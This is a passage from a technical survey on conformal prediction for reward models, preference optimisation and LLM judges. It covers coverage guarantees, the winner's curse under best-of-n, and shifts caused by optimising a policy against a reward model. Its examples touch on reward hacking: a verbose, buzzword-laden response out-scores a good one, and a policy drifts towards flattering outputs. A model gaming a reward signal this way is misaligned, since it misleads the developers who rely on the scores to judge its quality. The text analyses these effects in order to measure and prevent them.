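An interval for the "true reward" of a single response therefore has no definite target until someone fixes the constant for each prompt. Xu and colleagues warn that this also undermines a popular way of measuring uncertainty, training several reward models and comparing their scores. The scores may differ because of real uncertainty or because each model has learned a different constant. Differences between the scores of two responses to the same prompt do not have this problem.

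Even a well-defined reward difference can be hard to interpret. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only as a small reward margin. The margin is zero for two nearly identical answers, and also for a blunt answer and a gentle one that split raters evenly.

Some reward models try to separate these cases by predicting a mean *r* and a standard deviation *s* for each response, so that

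$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. But multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so preference pairs cannot fix the scale of the uncertainty either. Fang and colleagues fix it with two extra yes-or-no labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. Two probabilities are enough to solve for two unknowns. In their experiments the extra labels came from other reward models or from judges, so the resulting scale is only as meaningful as theirs.

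### LatentCP-DPO

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method of Zheng and colleagues to reward differences and then trains a policy on the result. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the policy's probabilities, relative to those of a fixed reference model, as an implicit reward.

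The reward difference *d* is the reward of A minus the reward of B. The method needs two error rates, α for *d* and a smaller one, γ, for the winner.

1. Train a first policy on part of the labelled pairs and freeze it.
2. Calibrate on the remaining pairs, so that prediction sets for the winner have coverage of at least 1 − γ.
3. For a new pair, keep every *d* under which the Bradley–Terry model gives the prediction set a probability of at least 1 − γ/α.

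If the prediction set is {A}, step 3 keeps the differences with σ(*d*) ≥ 1 − γ/α, which means

$$d \ge \ln\frac{\alpha - \gamma}{\gamma}.$$

For {B}, the inequality reverses and the sign flips. For {A, B}, every difference stays, and Liu and colleagues use the same rule for the empty set.

The proof starts from the fact that the winner falls outside its prediction set with probability at most γ. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the probability of an outcome outside the set under the true difference *d* is therefore at most γ on average. By Markov's inequality, this probability exceeds γ/α in at most a fraction α of cases. Step 3 drops the true difference only in those cases.

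If the preference model is wrong, the bound on miscoverage becomes

$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\gamma}\right).$$

Here Δ is the average distance between the raters' real choice probabilities and those the model derives from the true rewards. For a pair, the distance is the absolute difference between the two probabilities that A wins.

Choosing γ involves a trade-off. The table shows how often a single winner is possible with the perfect model described earlier, at α = 0.1.

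| γ | What {A} shows about *d* | Implied chance that A wins | Largest share of single-winner sets | Miscoverage bound if Δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | at least 0 | at least 50% | 65% | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | at least ln 4 ≈ 1.4 | at least 80% | 40% | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | at least ln 9 ≈ 2.2 | at least 90% | 20% | 0.60 |

A single-winner set shows only that A is no worse than B when γ = 0.05, whereas at γ = 0.01 it shows that A is better by a large margin, but such sets are rare even for a perfect model. A smaller γ also makes the miscoverage bound proportionally more sensitive to errors in the preference model. An average error of 5 percentage points doubles the bound at γ = 0.05 and multiplies it by six at γ = 0.01.

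Errors of that size could arise if, for example, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. No three rewards can reproduce these preferences, because the reward differences around the loop must add up to zero. If all three rewards are equal, the Bradley–Terry model is off by 0.1 on every pair, and the bound at γ = 0.05 is 0.3. We could avoid the error by defining *d* separately for each pair as the log-odds of the raters' choice, but then *d* would no longer be the difference between two responses' rewards. A developer also can't measure Δ without many raters per pair.

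### Training on the worst case

Liu and colleagues use these sets to make training more cautious. They train the policy on additional unlabelled pairs to do as well as possible under the least favourable *d* in each set. When the set is {A}, plain DPO would push the policy's implied probability that A wins towards 100%, but their method stops at 1 − γ/α, which is 90% for γ = 0.01 and α = 0.1. When the set is {A, B}, their method pushes that probability towards 50%. With γ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, it does so even when the set contains only one response, so the policy would learn nothing from any pair.

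More unlabelled pairs do not remove this pull, because the prediction sets stay as calibration left them. For a problem built to be hard, Liu and colleagues prove that, with some fixed positive probability, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at least a constant times

$$\frac{k}{n_{\text{opt}}} + \left(1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\alpha}\right)^2\left(\gamma + \frac{1}{n_{\text{cal}}}\right),$$

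where *k* measures the complexity of the policies considered, and the two *n*'s count the unlabelled and the calibration pairs. Only the first term shrinks as unlabelled data accumulate.

The bias can be small. In a simulation with known rewards, the shortfall dropped from 5.66 × 10⁻⁴ with 128 unlabelled pairs to 2.73 × 10⁻⁵ with about a million, close to its floor of 2.66 × 10⁻⁵.

The main experiment used rankings instead of pairs. Each prompt had six responses, which can be ranked in 720 ways. The prompts and responses came from Nectar, a dataset that GPT-4 ranked, so the labels reflect GPT-4's preferences rather than people's. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with α = 0.30 and γ = 0.20, then built new prediction sets for the rankings from each trained policy.

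The sets were 2.78% smaller than with plain DPO, averaged over 50 coverage levels between 75% and 95%. At about 80% coverage, they contained 301 rankings instead of 311, which is still over 40% of all rankings. Pairwise accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for plain DPO. These are small gains for a method that needs a calibration set and a second round of training.

Liu and colleagues also found the trade-off in γ on Nectar. With α fixed at 0.30, all rankings in the prediction set agreed on the order of at least one pair for 0.15% of prompts at γ = 0.01 and for 28.34% at γ = 0.28.

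None of this tests coverage of the hidden rewards, which requires knowing them. To test it, Liu and colleagues assigned made-up rewards to responses from Nectar and simulated the rankings. The sets contained the true rewards 97.5% of the time, although the guarantee at α = 0.30 was only 70%, so the sets were much larger than they needed to be. Swapping two neighbouring responses in a tenth of the rankings barely changed the coverage.

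The caution seems to help most when labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels in HelpSteer2 and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for 16 passes over the data. Between the fourth and eighth passes, plain DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%.

With the original human labels, the same small model reached 59.7% accuracy on HelpSteer2, against 58.4% for plain DPO. At a nominal coverage of 90%, its prediction sets included the recorded winner 89% of the time and contained 1.66 responses on average. No set is empty at that accuracy, so about two thirds of the sets contained both responses. All the misses were in the remaining third, where the set's only response was the recorded winner only about 67% of the time.

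## What have experiments with conformal reward models and judges shown?

If the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, the coverage guarantee is proven and doesn't need to be tested. Experiments are needed to measure how wide the intervals are for real ratings, and to test whether a policy learns better when its training uses the intervals.

### Counting the bins between quantiles

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For each response, it predicts *K* + 1 quantiles of the rating, at evenly spaced levels, and uses the median as the reward. The model learns the quantiles with the pinball loss, as in conformalized quantile regression, but the nonconformity score is different.

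Neighbouring quantiles mark out *K* bins, and the rating should fall into each bin with probability 1/*K*. The bins are narrow where ratings are likely and wide where they are unlikely. For each *m* from 1 to *K*, let $J_m(x)$ be the narrowest run of *m* neighbouring bins for response *x*. The nonconformity score of a rating *y* is the number of bins in the shortest such run that contains it:

$$S(x, y) = \min\{m : y \in J_m(x)\}$$

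Calibration then works as usual. If *K* is 10 and the threshold is 9, every new response gets its narrowest run of nine bins. That run is narrower when the quantiles are closer together.

This construction is more fragile than conformalized quantile regression, which can widen an interval as far as necessary. Here the widest possible interval runs from the lowest quantile to the highest, so 90% coverage is impossible if more than 10% of ratings fall outside that range.

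The proof also requires the narrowest run of bins of each length to contain the narrowest runs of all shorter lengths, which does not always happen. For example, if four bins have widths of 1, 4, 2 and 2, the narrowest single bin is the first, but the narrowest pair is the last two. A rating in the first bin has a score of 1, yet a threshold of 2 gives an interval that excludes it. Pan and colleagues assume that the distribution of ratings has a single peak, which rules this out if the predicted quantiles are accurate. But a poor reward model may predict two peaks, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the model.

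If the predicted quantiles also converge to the true ones as the data grow, coverage approaches 90% for almost every individual response. Convergence is a strong assumption for responses unlike the training data.

### Do the widths pick out errors?

Pan and colleagues tested the method on ratings of single responses: helpfulness in HelpSteer, the overall score in UltraFeedback, and the severity level in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They calibrated on 20% of each training split and tested on the same dataset's test split, so the experiment did not deliberately include out-of-distribution responses. All methods started from the same existing reward model.

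Each method ranked the test responses by its own uncertainty and kept the more certain half. The measure is R² on that half, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating.

| Dataset | Random half | Plain split conformal | Best baseline | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.378 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
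| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.866 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The interval widths seem informative, since predictions are much better on the more certain half of the responses than on a random half. The new method's lead of 0.016 to 0.030 over the best baselines is harder to interpret, because each method chose its own half and the scores therefore come from different responses. However, the new method also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets.

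The results for plain split conformal prediction are another reason for caution. That method normally gives every response the same interval width, so it cannot rank them, yet it beat the random half by 0.016 to 0.046. Gaps of this size can apparently arise without a better estimate of uncertainty, and Pan and colleagues do not report how much the results vary across training runs.

Their main results don't include the intervals' coverage or average width, so we don't know whether the 90% intervals contained 90% of the ratings, even on familiar data.

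### Using the width in training

The intended use is in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and converts their rewards into "advantages" by subtracting the group's mean reward μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ. It then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

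Pan and colleagues illustrate the danger with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good, concise response gets a reward of 8, and a long-winded one full of buzzwords gets 20. The four rewards average 9, so the good response has an advantage of −0.15 and the long-winded one has an advantage of +1.66.

Their remedy treats the width of each interval as noise in the reward:

1. Divide the width for response *i* by 1.645 (for 90% intervals) to get a noise level $\sigma_i$.
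2. Subtract the average of the $\sigma_i^2$ from the group's variance $\sigma^2$. What remains is the "signal" variance $\sigma_s^2$, which a small constant keeps above zero.
3. Compute the advantage as

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_i^2} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_s}.$$

The first fraction is close to 1 for a narrow interval and close to 0 for a very wide one.

Suppose the long-winded response has an interval 20 points wide and the other three have intervals 2 points wide. The long-winded response's advantage drops from 1.66 to about 0.17, as intended. But the good response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.33, so the policy learns to avoid it more strongly.

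This happens because μ is still the ordinary mean, which the long-winded response pulls up to 9. Changing the interval widths cannot change the sign of an advantage. Step 2 also shrinks $\sigma_s$, which magnifies the advantages of the responses with narrow intervals, including the undeserved penalty. The other three responses average 5.3, so a mean that gave the long-winded one little weight would have given the good response a positive advantage.

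The noise estimate is also twice as large as it should be, because it divides the full width of the 90% interval by 1.645, and a normal distribution's 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. A more fundamental problem is that the interval is wide when raters disagree about a response, even if the model predicts the median perfectly, and the formula then discounts the response as though the prediction were unreliable. If the average noise exceeds the variance of the rewards in a group, all the advantages shrink to nearly zero and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt.

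Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their main experiments involve no policy training. They leave a broader evaluation of online training to future work. They warn that a severe shift during policy optimisation may make the intervals unreliable, because the calibration set comes from the training distribution.

### Coverage and width for LLM judges

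Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the coverage and width of prediction intervals for judges that rate text from 1 to 5. They used the log-probabilities that a judge assigned to the five possible ratings as inputs to conformal methods that predict the human rating. This requires only one run of the judge per text.

Their largest test used SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries. Three people had rated each summary for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance, and the label was the average of the three ratings. They also used four sets of about 200 reasoning examples each, with human ratings of overall quality. They randomly split each dataset into halves for calibration and testing, and repeated this 30 times with a coverage target of 90%.

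The table gives average widths and coverage with GPT-4o mini as the judge. R2CCP and conditional histogram regression both divide the rating scale into bins and estimate each bin's probability, much as Pan and colleagues do with quantiles.

| Human rating | Conformalized quantile regression | R2CCP | Conditional histogram regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary consistency | 1.15 (94%) | 0.69 (91%) | 0.67 (89%) |
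| Summary fluency | 1.44 (93%) | 0.92 (89%) | 0.94 (89%) |
| Summary relevance | 2.09 (91%) | 1.97 (90%) | 1.74 (83%) |
| Summary coherence | 2.87 (93%) | 2.62 (90%) | 2.41 (83%) |
| Reasoning, CosmosQA | 3.53 (95%) | 2.96 (86%) | 2.54 (73%) |
| Reasoning, GSM8K | 3.53 (96%) | 2.15 (85%) | 1.98 (79%) |

The scores run from 1 to 5, a range of 4 points. An interval 0.69 points wide for consistency would let a developer tell good summaries from bad ones, but the interval for coherence is 2.62 points wide, about two thirds of the scale. On the reasoning examples, only one method in the table reaches 90% coverage, and its intervals span nearly the whole scale.

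Low coverage is more surprising, because random splits make the data exchangeable. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning datasets are too small for good calibration, and they found that R2CCP's coverage rose with larger calibration sets. But if a procedure is valid, a small calibration set only makes its coverage vary more between splits, and cannot lower the average over 30 splits to 73%.

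The size of the calibration set doesn't explain the worst result either. On SummEval, with about 800 calibration examples, a method designed for ordered categories covered only 13.65% of the fluency ratings when GPT-4o mini was the judge. These implementations must depart from the conditions of the proof in some way, possibly because some methods fit and calibrate their models on overlapping data. Developers should check coverage on fresh labels even when a method has a proven guarantee.

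Sheng and colleagues improve coverage by moving the ends of each interval to ratings that can occur. An average of three whole-number ratings is always a multiple of a third, so an interval from 4.6 to 4.9 becomes 4.67 to 5. This can't reduce coverage, because moving an end inwards to the nearest possible rating excludes no possible ratings, and moving it outwards can only add them. The adjustment raised the coverage of conditional histogram regression from 73% to 82% on CosmosQA, still short of the target. It raised another method's coverage from 86% to 96% on a different reasoning set, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge.

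They also tried replacing the judge's score with the midpoint of the interval. GPT-4o mini's raw fluency scores were 1.98 points away from the human average, while the midpoints of the R2CCP intervals were only 0.49 away. Most of this gain probably comes from fitting a model to human ratings, which corrects a judge that consistently scores too low or too high. The ranking of the summaries improved less. For relevance, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.51 to 0.55, but averaging the five ratings, weighted by the judge's own probabilities, gave 0.57. Since best-of-n depends only on the ranking, it would benefit little from the midpoints.

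Showing the judge the interval did not reliably help either. When its first rating fell outside the interval, the judge often did not move to the next whole number. If it could give fractional ratings, it often moved to the nearest end of the interval.

### Three judges instead of one

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines intervals from three judges because a single judge's intervals reflect that judge's quirks. Each judge produces an interval from 40% of the data. The method averages the lower ends and the upper ends, giving more weight to judges that have agreed with the others in the past. The averaged interval has no coverage guarantee, so a final conformal step, on a separate 10% of the data, widens or narrows it to restore 90% coverage. The remaining half is for testing.

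The design is sound because the final step treats the averaged interval as a fixed prediction, so the usual proof applies. With 200 reasoning examples, that step uses about 20 for calibration and sets the threshold at the 19th smallest score. Average coverage should then be at least 19/21, or 90.5%.

The results do not fit this. On CosmosQA, conditional histogram regression had coverage of 73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7% with the three single judges, and 74.0% with the combination. The combined interval width, 2.54, is almost exactly the mean of the three single-judge widths. Most of the other combined results are also close to the mean of the three judges. If the final step had worked as the theorem requires, it would have widened these intervals until coverage reached about 90%.

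Liu's figures are weak evidence that combining judges makes intervals more stable, though it may well do so. Liu takes the 74.0% as a sign of robustness because it is higher than the worst judge's figure, but any average would be too. The single-judge results are also identical to those of Sheng and colleagues, even though each judge should have had less calibration data.

### Choosing how many answers to sample

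Conformal tools can serve purposes other than an interval around a preference score. In *Know What You Don't Know*, the aim is to save computation when a language model solves mathematics problems. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability *C* is

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For *C* = 0.99, this is 7 attempts if *p* is 0.5 and 44 if *p* is 0.1. An overestimate of *p* therefore leads to too few attempts, so the method uses a predicted 10% quantile of *p* instead of a central estimate.

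Each training label is a success rate over eight sampled continuations. The training data came from 500 questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The tests used other MATH problems and 60 harder ones from AIME, a mathematics competition. The AIME test therefore measures calibration under a shift in the questions, but it does not measure coverage.

Across six language models, retraining reduced the expected calibration error from 10–28% to 9–15% on MATH, and from 24–51% to 0.4–10% on AIME. The error was lower on AIME, the harder benchmark, partly because most of the models almost always failed there, so predicting failure every time would look well calibrated. When every confidence bin counted equally, however few predictions it held, the error on AIME was still 13–40%.

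The calibrated quantiles made sampling more efficient. With 64 attempts at every MATH problem, Llama-3.1-8B reached 64.4% accuracy. Choosing the number of attempts from the calibrated quantile gave 62.2% with 36% of the attempts. The original reward model was so overconfident that its estimates almost always led to a single attempt, and accuracy fell to 46.7%. On AIME, the calibrated version used over 90% of the full budget for every model, which is reasonable because the models rarely solve those problems.

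One theorem applies when *p* is at least the predicted quantile for a share 1 − β of inputs. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds and is selected, averaged over inputs, is then at least *C*(1 − β), or 89% for *C* = 0.99 and β = 0.1. The theorem also assumes unlimited attempts and a reward model that always identifies a correct answer. A conformal correction can make the condition on *p* hold for exchangeable data, but the experiments use the uncorrected quantile, and the main text does not report how often *p* fell below it.

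### Weighting preference pairs by their answers

*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the answers in a preference pair. The researchers reason that a comparison means little if both answers are unreliable. An answer gets a low nonconformity score if the language model produces it often in repeated sampling, or if it resembles the most frequent answer. They use 100 calibration examples per dataset to set thresholds for prediction sets with 50% and 80% coverage of correct answers.

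The sets then determine how much weight each pair of answers gets in training. If both answers belong to the same set, the weight depends on that set's level, and if they belong to different sets, it is the average of the two sets' weights. With levels of 50% and 80%, the weights are apparently 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. Each weight multiplies the pair's ordinary loss in either DPO or reward model training.

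Chen and colleagues regard the set with higher coverage as more reliable, which is doubtful. Its coverage is higher because its looser threshold includes answers that the 50% set leaves out as too unusual. Even if an 80% set is perfectly valid, that doesn't mean each answer in it is 80% likely to be correct, and it isn't clear what "correct" would mean for a summary.

Even so, the weighted training did slightly better than unweighted training in all 18 comparisons, which covered three language models, three datasets and two training methods. GPT-4o graded the outputs on a 100-point scale, and the gains ranged from 0.31 to 1.62 points. In head-to-head comparisons on summaries, GPT-4o preferred the weighted model over plain DPO 56% to 64% of the time.

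The consistency of the gains suggests that the weights help, but the main results do not include the coverage of the sets. The calibration and test prompts also came from the same datasets. The experiments therefore support this way of weighting training data, but do not show whether the guarantee behind the weights holds or contributes to the gains.

### How much the underlying model matters

*RewardUQ* compared four simpler alternatives to conformal methods for estimating uncertainty on preference pairs. Two train an ensemble, either of small output layers or of lightweight adapters throughout the language model, and use the spread of the members' scores as the measure of uncertainty. A third switches off random parts of a DPO-trained model and measures how much its implicit reward changes. The fourth fits a Bayesian linear layer on top of a language model.

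Each method gives a response a reward *r* and an uncertainty *u*. *RewardUQ* uses these to form the interval *r* ± β*u*, where β is a chosen multiplier, and counts the model as confident about a pair of responses if their intervals do not overlap. For the ensembles, it also penalises rewards far from zero, so that members do not disagree merely because each has learned a different constant offset.

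Two kinds of metric then capture validity and usefulness, much like coverage and width. The bound calibration error measures how far the lower bounds on the probability of winning exceed the actual frequency of wins. Bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would score perfectly. The ranking score therefore rewards confident correct verdicts and penalises confident wrong ones:

$$\frac{\text{confident and right}}{\text{right} + 0.2 \times \text{wrong}} - \frac{\text{confident and wrong}}{\text{wrong} + 0.2 \times \text{right}}$$

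Suppose a reward model is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs and confident about 500 of those. It is also confident about 40 of the 200 pairs it gets wrong. Its ranking score is 500/840 − 40/360, or 0.48.

The Bayesian layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored below the ensemble of output layers when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The language model's size and earlier training affected the results most. Methods that leave the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs, than when it was a general-purpose model. Larger models also did better, but the gains shrank as size increased, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. In the two cases it examined closely, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all four methods had a bound calibration error below 1%.

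This makes it harder to generalise from the small lead that Pan and colleagues report, because they used only one starting model. Their gain of 0.016 to 0.030 in R² might grow or disappear with another. For LLM judges, the choice of conformal method can matter more than the choice of model. When Sheng and colleagues tested three judges on summary consistency, R2CCP's intervals were 0.61 to 0.69 points wide, while those from conformalized quantile regression were 0.98 to 1.16 points wide, partly because they covered more than the required 90%.

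*RewardUQ* leaves out policy training to evaluate the uncertainty estimates separately from the complications of reinforcement learning. Its test responses come from a new benchmark, but not from a policy trained to raise the reward model's score.

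## Why does optimising against a reward model break exchangeability?

The coverage proof uses exchangeability once, to show that the error on a new output is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration errors. Four things can make this false, and a single training run can involve all of them:

- The policy has changed since the developer collected the calibration responses.
- The developer keeps only the responses with the highest scores, as in best-of-n.
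- The policy has learned from the same scores that the intervals are supposed to check.
- The raters or their guidelines have changed, so the same response would now get a different label.

### A changed policy

Suppose flattering responses, like the legal advice in the earlier example, make up 5% of the calibration set and have only 40% coverage, while overall coverage is 90%. If training raises the share of flattering responses to 50%, overall coverage falls to 66%, even though the reward model and the raters have not changed. At a share of 94%, it falls to 43%.

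Optimising against a reward model causes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of responses changes but each response would still get the same label. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that if coverage held for each input separately, no covariate shift could reduce it. This conditional coverage is impossible without further assumptions, so the 90% coverage guarantee holds only for the mix of responses in the calibration set.

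Training the reward model on more preference pairs from the initial policy may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* considers a reward model that cannot match human judgement everywhere. The parameters that best fit the initial policy's responses then differ from those that best fit a later policy's responses. Even with unlimited pairs, training may not reach the policy that people would like best.

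### Keeping the highest score

Selection can ruin coverage even if the policy never changes. Suppose a response's true quality *Q* and the reward model's error *E* are independent standard normal variables, and the score is *R* = *Q* + *E*. |*E*| is below 1.645 for 90% of random responses, so a developer who calibrates on them gets a 90% interval for quality of *R* ± 1.645. The developer then samples *n* responses to a new prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

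1. Quality and error contribute equally to the score. Among responses with score *r*, the error therefore averages *r*/2, with a variance of 1/2.
2. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score is √2 *M*, where *M* is the largest of *n* standard normal draws. For *n* = 16, *M* averages 1.77 and the winning score averages 2.50. Half of that, 1.25, is error.
3. The winner's error is therefore (*M* + *N*)/√2, where *N* is another independent standard normal variable. The interval contains the true quality when |*M* + *N*| ≤ 1.645√2 = 2.326.
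4. For *n* = 16, *M* + *N* has a mean of 1.77 and a standard deviation of 1.14. Treating it as normal gives coverage of Φ((2.33 − 1.77)/1.14) = Φ(0.49), or 69%.

Without the approximation in step 4, coverage is

$$\int n\,\varphi(m)\,\Phi(m)^{n-1}\,\big[\Phi(2.326-m)-\Phi(-2.326-m)\big]\,dm,$$

where φ is the standard normal density. The results are:

| *n* | Winner's average score | Winner's average error | Coverage |
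|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 85% |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 69% |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 50% |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 32% |

Best-of-n still works here, since the winner's true quality rises as fast as its error. But from *n* = 16 on, nearly every miss is an overestimate. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) notes that intervals that ignore selection typically fall short of their nominal coverage.

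A better prediction of quality can avoid this loss of coverage. In this example, *R*/2 predicts quality better than the score *R* does. Its error, *Q* − *R*/2, is independent of *R*, so the interval *R*/2 ± 1.16 has 90% coverage for every *n*. A reward model trained to predict ratings would learn some of this shrinkage, but it would have little data on extreme scores, since only about 2 in 1,000 random responses score as high as the average winner at *n* = 256. Halving the score is also right only for these particular normal distributions. If large errors are more common than large differences in quality, an extreme score is mostly error.

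### Calibrating on the winners

A developer can account for the winner's curse by calibrating on winning responses. For each calibration prompt, the developer samples *n* responses, keeps the response the reward model scores highest and asks people to rate it. If the policy, the reward model and *n* are fixed and the prompts are exchangeable, these winners are exchangeable with the winner for a new prompt, and the ordinary proof applies again.

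Angelopoulos and colleagues prove more generally that a threshold computed from only the selected calibration examples gives 90% coverage for a selected test example, as long as the selection rule treats calibration and test examples alike. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) calls this selection-conditional coverage, meaning the probability that the prediction set contains the true label, given that the rule selected the example.

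In the example with *n* = 16, recalibration widens the interval from *R* ± 1.645 to about *R* ± 2.3. Calibrating the two ends separately instead gives an interval from 2.6 below the score to 0.1 above it. This is narrower than even the original interval because winners' errors vary less than those of random responses.

The developer needs a newly labelled calibration set whenever *n*, the policy or the reward model changes. For example, if the developer calibrates the *R* ± 2.3 interval at *n* = 16 and later raises *n* to 256, coverage falls to about 65%. Old ratings of random responses are a poor substitute, because so few of those responses score as high as a winner.

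Developers also select among policies, for example when they choose a checkpoint to release. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true miss rate of 10%, and the developer measures each on 200 labelled outputs. The lowest measured rate will be about 6% on average. Picking the most heavily optimised candidate that still looks safe similarly favours candidates whose risk the data happen to understate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) warn of this bias in *Conformal Policy Control*, which presents a method for deciding how far a new policy may depart from a safe one.

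### A policy trained on the scores

Protein engineers had this problem before reward models for language became common. An engineer measures the fitness of some proteins (their brightness, say), trains a regression model on the measurements, and then designs a new protein that the model predicts to be fitter than any of them. Should the engineer believe the prediction? Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, named the underlying difficulty *feedback covariate shift*. It has three conditions:

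1. The training examples are independent draws from one distribution.
2. The new input comes from a distribution that depends on those training examples.
3. The distribution of labels for a given input stays the same.

Replace proteins with responses, fitness with quality and the regression model with a reward model, and this describes policy training. The mathematics is also nearly the same. Fannjiang and colleagues sampled proteins with probability proportional to exp(λμ(*x*)), where μ(*x*) is the predicted fitness of protein *x* and λ sets the strength of the optimisation. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the initial policy π₀. The policy that maximises the penalised reward is

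$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

so 1/β plays the role of λ.

In the earlier example, quality and error are independent standard normals. Optimising with strength λ raises the average of each by λ. Coverage of the old interval becomes Φ(1.645 − λ) − Φ(−1.645 − λ), which is 74% for λ = 1 and 36% for λ = 2. This happens even if the policy has no information about the reward model's errors, because optimisation moves it towards high-scoring outputs, which have more error on average.

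Optimising a policy against a reward model shifts the distribution of outputs, as any change of policy can, but it also makes the new outputs depend on the labelled data used to train the reward model. A developer can remove this dependence by calibrating on labels that were not used in training. Once the reward model is fixed, the calibration examples and the policy's outputs are independent, and only ordinary covariate shift remains, as Fannjiang and colleagues show. The intervals still need a correction for that shift, such as likelihood-ratio weighting.

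Keeping the calibration labels out of training is hard because they can influence it indirectly. If the developer rewards the policy with the lower end of each conformal interval, the policy depends on the calibration set. Prinster and colleagues note that using prediction sets to choose a policy creates this dependence and invalidates the coverage guarantee.

Repeated rounds of training cause a related problem. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023) observe in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* that when a model repeatedly picks the next experiment, a random held-out subset of past data does not represent the points it will try next, because the aim is to find better ones. Similarly, if a developer pooled human ratings from three rounds of policy training and split them at random, the intervals would have the right coverage on the held-out ratings but possibly much lower coverage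 on the fourth round's policy.

Strong optimisation can also produce outputs for which no useful interval can be given. In an experiment on proteins from the shell of a virus, Fannjiang and colleagues corrected for the shift and kept coverage close to 90% at every strength of optimisation. But at the highest strength, more than 17% of the designed proteins got a prediction set of infinite size.

### New raters or new guidelines

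The third condition of feedback covariate shift can fail for preferences because a response's rating depends on the rater, whereas a protein's fitness is the same whoever measures it, apart from measurement noise. If a developer hires a new contractor, recruits raters in another country, or tells raters to stop rewarding length, responses identical to those in the calibration set can get different labels.

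In the example with normal errors, coverage falls from 90% to 86% if the new raters score every response half a point lower. If they score a full point lower, it falls to 74%, the same as under optimisation with λ = 1.

Prediction sets for pairs can hide such a change. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, half of the sets contained both responses, and the other half contained a single response, which was the right winner 80% of the time. If new guidelines reversed a random tenth of the labels, accuracy on the single-response sets would fall to 74%. Coverage would fall only from 90% to 87%, because a set with both responses always contains the winner.

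The developer cannot detect a change in raters' standards from unlabelled outputs, because the outputs look the same. Corrections for covariate shift do not help either, because they are valid only if the labels for a given output have not changed. The developer has to collect labels from the new raters, preferably including some on responses that the old raters also judged, to distinguish a change in standards from a change in the policy.

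### How much coverage can a shift cost?

A general bound applies to all of these shifts, provided that the new output is independent of the calibration set. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If *P* is the distribution of calibration examples and *P*′ that of test examples, both including their labels, then

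$$\text{coverage under } P' \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-d_{TV}(P,P').$$

Correia and Louizos (2025) give a version of the proof in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. Once calibration has set the threshold, the error being below it is a single event, so its probability can differ between *P* and *P*′ by at most the total variation distance between them. Averaging over calibration sets preserves this bound.

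The bound is useful for small changes. If new guidelines change the labels of 5% of outputs and nothing else, the distance is at most 0.05, and coverage is at least 85%. The same holds if 5% of outputs come from a new source, whatever they look like.

For best-of-n, the distance between winners and random responses is exactly

$$n^{-1/(n-1)}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

when scores have no ties. The next table compares the resulting bound with the actual coverage in the normal example. It also includes a tighter bound, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two distributions of absolute errors. This is the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions.

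| *n* | Total variation distance | Coverage it guarantees | Coverage guaranteed by the distance between errors | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 43% | 82% | 85% |
| 16 | 0.78 | 12% | 60% | 69% |
| 64 | 0.92 | none | 41% | 50% |
| 256 | 0.97 | none | 27% | 32% |

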